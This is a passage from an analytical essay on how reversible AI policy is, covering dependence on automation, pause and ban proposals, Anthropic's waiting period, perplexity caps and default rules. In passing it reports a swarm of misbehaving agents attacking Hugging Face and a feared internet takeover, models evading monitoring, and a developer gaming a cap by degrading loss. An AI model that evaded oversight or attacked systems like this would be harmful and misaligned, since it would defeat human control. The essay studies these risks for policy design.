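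Steps that are reversible one at a time can become irreversible together. A hypothetical hospital has ten departments that each need 20 people. If AI takes over one department and then fails, the other nine can lend two people each, and the department can reopen with 18. If AI takes over nine departments and then fails in all of them, the remaining 20 people have to do the work of 200. The hospital could hire from outside if it were the only one to have automated, but not if every other hospital had done the same. Each decision to automate looked safe partly because the earlier ones had left enough people in reserve.

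The fall in hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI would therefore matter whatever its cause, since people who never get a first job in a field rarely become experts in it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) applies a similar argument to government. It argues that each time officials bypass human judgement because it is slow and expensive, their institution gets worse at exercising it. Eventually, on this account, people still have their votes and formal authority but can no longer challenge the AI's decisions.

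The most thorough reply, Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People also notice what is happening to them and resist. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on AI. Jedlička also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a single worldwide loss of control less likely. A country that automated slowly might keep experts whom others could learn from.

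This makes a smooth slide into dependence less plausible, but resistance does not always succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also thinks people whose livelihoods depend on AI may form a powerful bloc to defend it, so there could be a long conflict instead of a recovery.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* questions whether handing over decisions is bad. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to delegate to AI that is reliably on their side could be a grave mistake. This is a good objection to treating every loss of human control as a disaster, but its strength depends largely on whose side the AI is on. A ministry's AI could serve the ministry faithfully and still neglect the citizens it is supposed to help.

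The same essay asks whether society could respond to these problems as they emerge, which may not be possible in a sudden AI takeover or a coup. Adaptive governance assumes that it could, and this is probably the central point of disagreement. A slow process gives more warning, but Kulveit and colleagues expect it to damage the means of correcting course, including elections, public debate and workers' bargaining power. More time helps if people come to understand the problem before they lose the ability to act on it, but no society has gone far enough through this process to show which would happen first.

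*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that an organisation may keep the legal right and the physical means to stop a system but have no workable alternative to it. This dependence is not inevitable in any particular organisation. The paper suggests remedies familiar from other industries: independent fallback systems, staff who keep their skills, and tested procedures for switching over. All of these cost money every year, so a competitor can save money by going without them.

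### Rules that acquire defenders

A legislature can repeal a rule more easily than a developer can recall a downloaded model, but a rule's effects can outlast it because people arrange their affairs around it. The order against Fable lasted 18 days, and its effects have lasted longer. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, and its prospectus warns investors that similar actions could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they needed controls to establish the nationality of their AI users. Foreign customers that switched suppliers in June also had no particular reason to switch back in July.

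Postponing a rule can give some people an interest in postponing it again. For example, the EU exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before December 2027. The exemption is worth money because newcomers have to pay to comply, and every company with an exempt system would lose if the EU ended it. Job applicants might gain, but most do not know which system assessed them and are unlikely to organise over it.

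Rules already in force acquire defenders in much the same way. A company that has spent heavily on compliance may not want the legislature to abolish a duty that its smaller rivals struggle to meet, and the consultants who certify compliance won't want it abolished either. Delays and duties can therefore both have strong defenders, and which group wins may depend more on which arrangement came first than on which works better.

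Jedlička gives the width of railway tracks as an example of an early choice that lasted. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 required most new lines to use the more common of two competing widths. The Great Western Railway, the main user of the broader gauge, kept some broad track until 1892. The technical standards for the EU's AI Act could become fixed in a similar way. Once companies have organised their tests and documents around one standard, a later one has to be enough of an improvement to justify the cost of switching.

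A more hopeful railway example comes from 1886, when companies in the American South changed the width of more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days, after months of preparation. They had agreed on a date and a new width, and they all stood to gain from connecting with the rest of the country. Regulators may be able to replace an early AI standard quickly if they can arrange a similar agreement among companies that all stand to gain, though companies that profit from an exemption have no such reason to cooperate.

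### A test of reversibility

Before relying on a later correction, an overseer can ask who is able to withdraw the system, whether withdrawal would reach every copy, what has come to depend on the system, and what harm a false alarm would do. The cases below are ordered roughly from those where withdrawal restores the most to those where it restores the least.

| Case | Who holds the switch? | Does it reach every copy? | What depends on it? | Cost of a false alarm |
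|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model just after launch | The developer, or a government that can give it orders | Yes, unless someone has stolen the weights | Little so far | Lost work, and doubts about future supply |
| Hosted model after a year or more | The same | Yes, with the same exception | Habits, attachments and customers' software | Distress, and months of moving to something else |
| Exemption from a rule | The legislature | Yes, in law | Companies that planned around it | Money spent on unnecessary compliance |
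| AI in an essential service | The organisation, if it has an alternative | Usually | Patients or customers, and staff who no longer know the old methods | An interrupted service |
| Open or stolen weights | Whoever has a copy | No | Whatever people have built with the copies | Honest users stop, and the rest carry on |
| Published method | Nobody | No | Later work that uses it | Lost research, if people try to suppress it |
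| AI throughout an economy | Nobody alone | Only if many organisations act together | Jobs, skills and tax revenue | Possibly a collapse in essential services |

On 12 June, the answers to the first three questions were fairly reassuring for Fable, and the government seems to have misjudged the fourth. The answer to the third can change without anyone deciding to change it. If Fable had been running hospital bookings in several countries for three years, Anthropic could still have disabled it in an evening, but the hospitals might have needed months before they could manage without it.

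## What do the alternatives assume, and can flexible rules be designed to fail safely?

A government that worries about becoming dependent on AI, or about copies of AI systems that it cannot recall, might prefer to restrict the technology before either problem arises. But defenders of flexible rules have a strong argument that stricter alternatives also depend on forecasts, often more specific ones.

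### What a ban has to get right

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

The Act can work only if its list of traits identifies the danger. The magazine Reason argued in November that it would criminalise AI that people already use, which would be an error on the side of caution. A list can also leave something out, as OpenAI's did when it put long-range autonomy in a lesser category. Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, but this is also hard to define. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the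 frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointing out that companies have used AI for years to filter training data and speed up calculations on their chips. A ban needs a line somewhere between these uses and the other extreme, where a model builds its successor without any person understanding how.

Enforcement also has to keep working as the cost of reaching a given ability falls, because more organisations can then afford to build what the law forbids, and inspectors have to watch all of them. An American law also does little about developers in China, so its supporters must expect either that other countries will join or that it is acceptable for American companies to stop while others continue.

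In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) is unusually open about his forecasts about China. He speaks for the AI Futures Project, which wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. The plan therefore includes a response in case its main forecast is wrong, which most proposals for a pause lack.

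The last forecast is that people can bear the loss of AI's benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a two-year pause would lead to many deaths. The pause could also last longer than planned. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that investment drives much of AI's progress and depends on momentum, so a pause would probably turn into an "AI winter". This is speculative, since investors might wait if they knew when work would resume, but anyone who calls a pause temporary is assuming that they would.

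Opponents and supporters of a pause both rely on forecasts. Amodei calls stopping "infeasible and undesirable" because he expects authoritarian states to carry on and believes that developers can build AI safely. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) puts the median arrival of superintelligence in early 2028 if nobody slows down, and concludes that avoiding catastrophe may require a pause or an aggressive slowdown within 6 to 12 months. A reader who expected superintelligence in 2045 would have much less reason to accept that deadline.

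### Early rules and resilience

A detailed early rule depends less on predicting when AI will advance than on choosing categories that will fit later systems. Europe's AI Act grouped AI by use, and general-purpose models did not fit. Its drafters could have correctly predicted how fast AI would advance and still had this problem. Legislators can reduce the problem by writing duties in terms of harm, such as a duty not to discriminate in hiring, but duties that broad depend on technical standards, which have already delayed the Act.

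Building resilience seems to need the least foresight. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make it their main approach to catastrophic risk. They favour measures that would help in many futures, including better monitoring, stronger defences against hacking and protection for whistleblowers. They warn that drastic measures aimed at superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. For example, keeping powerful models in a few hands concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

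The case for these measures holds whatever one thinks of superintelligence, since a hospital with working backups recovers faster from any attack. But relying on them alone assumes that any harm will be small enough for society to survive. If the chance of an unsurvivable event were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 30 years would be 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. Smaller disasters during that time would teach people little about preventing an unsurvivable one. Narayanan and Kapoor have reasons to think such events unlikely, chiefly that AI spreads slowly through institutions, but their conclusion is still a forecast about AI.

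It may also be the forecast that matters most. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who are relaxed about catastrophe now expect AGI soon, but expect it to transform the physical world very slowly. To bring this out, she proposes imagining that in 2028 AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. How many years of progress, at the old human pace, would those fields then make in each calendar year? Relying on resilience and regular reviews is reasonable for someone who answers "two" but not for someone who answers "fifty", because laws take years to pass.

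### Planning to be wrong

If every policy needs forecasts, planners can at least write them down and prepare for their failure. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed a method for this, assumption-based planning, for the US Army as the Cold War was ending and many of the army's long-standing assumptions with it. It has five steps:

1. List the assumptions in a plan, including the ones nobody stated.
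2. Pick out those that are both "load-bearing", meaning that the plan would have to change if they failed, and vulnerable, meaning that they could plausibly fail within the plan's lifetime.
3. For each, choose a signpost, an observable event that would show the assumption is failing.
4. Find shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold.
5. Find hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

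The method starts from an existing plan, so it will not find a better one. It also works only if someone is willing to name assumptions that would embarrass the organisation.

Marjolijn Haasnoot and three co-authors extended the idea in 2013 with dynamic adaptive policy pathways, using water management in the Rhine delta in the Netherlands as their example. For each possible measure, such as raising a dike, planners work out the conditions under which it would no longer be good enough, called its adaptation tipping point. If a dike can cope with half a metre of sea level rise, its tipping point is half a metre, whether the sea reaches that level in 2060 or 2110. Planners then draw a diagram, like a metro map, that shows which measures remain available after each one fails and which early choices would rule out later ones.

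London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, works in a similar way. The Environment Agency published it in 2012 and designed it for water levels rising about 90 centimetres by 2100, with further options for a rise of up to 2.7 metres. The plan let the agency postpone deciding whether to replace the Thames Barrier, but required it to monitor a set of indicators and keep land free for later defences. After its first ten-year review, the agency moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It now plans to choose the barrier's successor by 2040 and have it working by 2070.

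The 30 years between those last two dates show why even this method needs a forecast. Planners have to start building before the old defences fail, so

trigger level = tipping point − (rate of rise × lead time).

Suppose the existing defences can cope with another 50 centimetres of sea-level rise and replacing them takes 30 years. If the sea rises by 8 millimetres a year, it will rise 24 centimetres during construction, so work must begin when the rise reaches 26 centimetres. At 15 millimetres a year, work must begin at 5 centimetres. The planners therefore need to know roughly how fast the sea might rise while they build, though not when it will reach a given level.

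Planning for floods on the Thames is easier than governing AI in several ways. A tide gauge measures the sea directly, building a better barrier does not make the sea rise faster, and one agency is responsible for the plan. AI capabilities can also grow exponentially, which is why Anthropic needed such large buffers. The 2026 proposals to slow AI down are partly attempts to make the AI problem more like the Thames one, by slowing capability growth until the safeguards are ready.

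### Buying time

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a call for pacing. In September Amodei adopted the phrase for a plan with three parts: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among democratic countries, and eventually coordination with authoritarian ones. He did not propose to halt training, and wrote that progress would still seem fast.

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misbehaving agents could attempt. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He argued that "an extra year or two" could now greatly reduce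 the risk. This is a forecast about safety research, and it would be wrong if researchers needed ten years, as Lifland's group thinks they might.

In November Amodei outlined a possible law. One of its five elements is a waiting period, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. He suggested starting with 60 to 90 days and letting an agency lengthen the period substantially. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

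Olle Häggström harshly criticised Amodei's proposal. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, with Amodei proposing to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he should have stopped. Häggström now thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50. He calculates that if AI passes beyond human control after six more generations of models, a 14-day wait for each generation would delay that by 84 days. His main objection is that Amodei recommends a longer wait but will not adopt it unless competitors do. Häggström argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so.

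Amodei's essay contains part of his reply. Even a limited wait prevents a new model from starting on its successor at once, and Anthropic may lengthen the wait. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he considers a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland also sees some value in practising the technique. These are fair reasons for a first step if a second follows. Häggström's moral argument is strong if one company stopping alone would delay the danger, but much weaker if a rival would reach the same point a few weeks later.

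### How much time does a wait add?

Häggström's 84 days is a generous figure, as he says himself, because it assumes that research stops during each wait. In fact the company carries on with its previous model. If that model supports research at a fraction f of the new one's speed, then n waits of W days each cost

n × W × (1 − f) days of progress.

Over six generations, if the old model is 70% as good as the new one, a 14-day wait delays progress by 25 days in total, a 60-day wait by 108 days and a 90-day wait by 162 days. A better old model shortens the total delay, so the wait achieves less.

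More detailed models give broadly similar results.

| Estimate | 14-day wait | 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Six waits, no research in the meantime | 84 days | 360 to 540 days |
| Gould and Bostock: delay to superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
| Lifland: delay to full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| Lifland: delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months |

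Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation. On their figures, the proposed law would not delay ASI by the year or two that Amodei wants. Each day of waiting adds 2.6 days of delay when the wait is 14 days and 2.1 when it is 60. Even at 2.1, a year's delay would require a wait of about 174 days. Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continued, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The security repairs may have been more useful than the delay.

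All these estimates depend on a disputed theory of how AI research speeds up. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapted the same model but assumed that AI improves only slowly at judging whether a promising result will matter outside the laboratory. In this version, AI that outperforms top experts arrives in February 2029, compared with June 2027 under the faster improvement that the original model assumes. Changing this one assumption moves the date by 20 months, about five times as much as the 60-day wait does in Gould and Bostock's calculation.

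### Dewar's method applied to the 14-day wait

A waiting period can be useful even if it barely changes the final date, because it gives staff time to find faults in a model before it starts helping to build the next one. That depends on further assumptions, which Dewar's method can reveal. The signposts and hedges below are suggestions, not part of Anthropic's commitment.

| Load-bearing assumption | Signpost that it is failing | Hedge |
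|---|---|---|
| Serious faults appear within 14 days | Staff first discover one after the wait has ended | Extend the next wait beyond the longest delay seen so far |
| Anthropic can tell which models advance the frontier | Outside evaluators disagree with its judgement | Apply the wait to every new model unless the evaluators agree to an exception |
| The previous model speeds up research much less | Research hardly slows during the wait | Limit the computing power available for research in the meantime |
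| Rivals do not take the lead by skipping the wait | A rival's models improve faster after Anthropic starts waiting | Press for a legal minimum that binds everyone |
| A model that is waiting does no harm | Attempts to steal it, or to get around its restrictions | Isolate it from the internet and from other research systems |

The first assumption is probably the weakest. OpenAI took 68 days from its agents' first note to the alert that exposed the attack on Hugging Face. A 14-day wait starting from that note would have ended long before the alert, and a 60-day wait would have ended during the attack. Only a 90-day wait would have lasted until the company understood the problem. One incident can't determine the right length, and a company looking for faults might find them sooner. But the incident does suggest that 14 days is a guess, and that Anthropic should record how long each serious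 fault takes to appear.

The wait also applies only to research aimed at improving future models. An agent in a security test could still attack someone on the first day, so the last hedge is needed no matter how long the wait is.

### Limits that move

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) responds to the same problem by arguing that there is reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes the company's two principles, which are that these limits should evolve and that passing each threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

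Unlike most AI rules, this puts the burden of proof on the developer. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, which seems too harsh. OpenAI does say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and it reports that pausing the training and testing of its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Without a number, though, nobody outside a company can tell whether it has crossed the limit.

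OpenAI's proposed yardstick is perplexity, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants companies to compare as part of shared safety standards. It measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. If a model gives the correct next token a probability pᵢ at each of N places, then

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss.

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that perplexity has stayed useful while many benchmarks became obsolete.

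Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but raised three objections to using the measure as a limit. One is that it covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text, and misses what the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

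The second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing their training to make the loss worse without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. If one token in 200 contains a Z and the model gives each of these a probability of one in a billion, this adds about 0.1 to the loss (20.7 ÷ 200) and raises perplexity by roughly a tenth, though the model can still write software or plan an attack.

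Kaplan's third objection is that if companies could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give models aims that people did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit could therefore slow progress but make the remaining progress more dangerous.

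Pachocki had acknowledged some of these problems, including progress outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing companies. How much they matter depends on how much progress could continue under a cap. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models did overall. If this held for closed models, progress that now takes 12 months would take about 23 under a cap (12 ÷ 0.52). That delay would be much longer than any waiting period in the table above, but Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to closed models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A cap set just below GPT-4's perplexity would have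 allowed nearly all of the company's advances in reasoning.

Kaplan would also track models' ability after all their training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. The second is closest to what OpenAI says its first threshold should depend on. Several indicators are harder to cheat than one, but someone still has to decide what happens when they conflict.

### Which way should a rule fail?

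Indicators will sometimes conflict or be inconclusive, so a rule's default matters at least as much as its threshold. A regulator can let developers proceed until someone shows harm, or make them wait until someone shows that proceeding is safe. The choice of default changes the decision only when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was in Anthropic's biology tests.

Suppose the evidence is ambiguous for 300 of 1,000 models, and 30 of those 300 are dangerous. If the default is to proceed, all 30 dangerous models go ahead. If the default is to hold, none of them do, but 270 harmless models are delayed. Holding is the better default if one dangerous model does more harm than nine needless delays. That is probably true for models that could help someone make a biological weapon, unless the delays last for years, but it is clearly not true for an app that recommends films.

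The choice also depends on which forecasts people are most likely to get wrong.

| Approach | Forecast errors it tolerates | Forecast errors that defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed until harm is shown | Exaggerating a danger, or expecting the wrong harm first | Overestimating the warning time, or how easily people can undo a release |
| Hold until safety is shown | Underestimating how fast AI will improve | Trusting a test that passes dangerous models, or expecting rivals to hold too |
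| Fixed waiting period | Not knowing which fault will appear | Expecting faults sooner than they appear |
| Ban on listed traits | Being wrong about when such systems will arrive | Leaving a dangerous trait off the list, or overestimating enforcement |
| Resilience | Not knowing where harm will come from | Expecting the first great harm to be survivable |

A flexible rule can fail safely if the cautious outcome follows when nobody acts. Amodei's proposed law only partly does this. Its waiting period starts at 60 to 90 days, and an agency has to act to lengthen it. The EPA has left many air quality reviews overdue, and this agency could easily do the same, leaving the waiting period at its initial length while the models changed. Legislators could instead start with a long waiting period, say 180 days, and let the agency shorten it for a particular model when outside evaluators find good evidence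 that the model's safeguards work. If the agency was understaffed or the evidence was ambiguous, the long waiting period would stay in place.

This arrangement also gives the work of gathering evidence to those with a reason to do it. A company that loses money every day its model waits will readily pay for tests, just as drug companies started their trials sooner once approval depended on it. Few people have as strong a reason to make the case for a longer wait. But companies would press the agency to accept weak evidence, and an agency afraid of blame might reject even strong evidence. Legislators could limit both problems by requiring the agency to publish what evidence it needs before a company submits a model, and to give written reasons for each decision by a fixed date. If the agency missed that date, the company could ask a court to order a decision, but the model would still have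 to wait until the agency made one.
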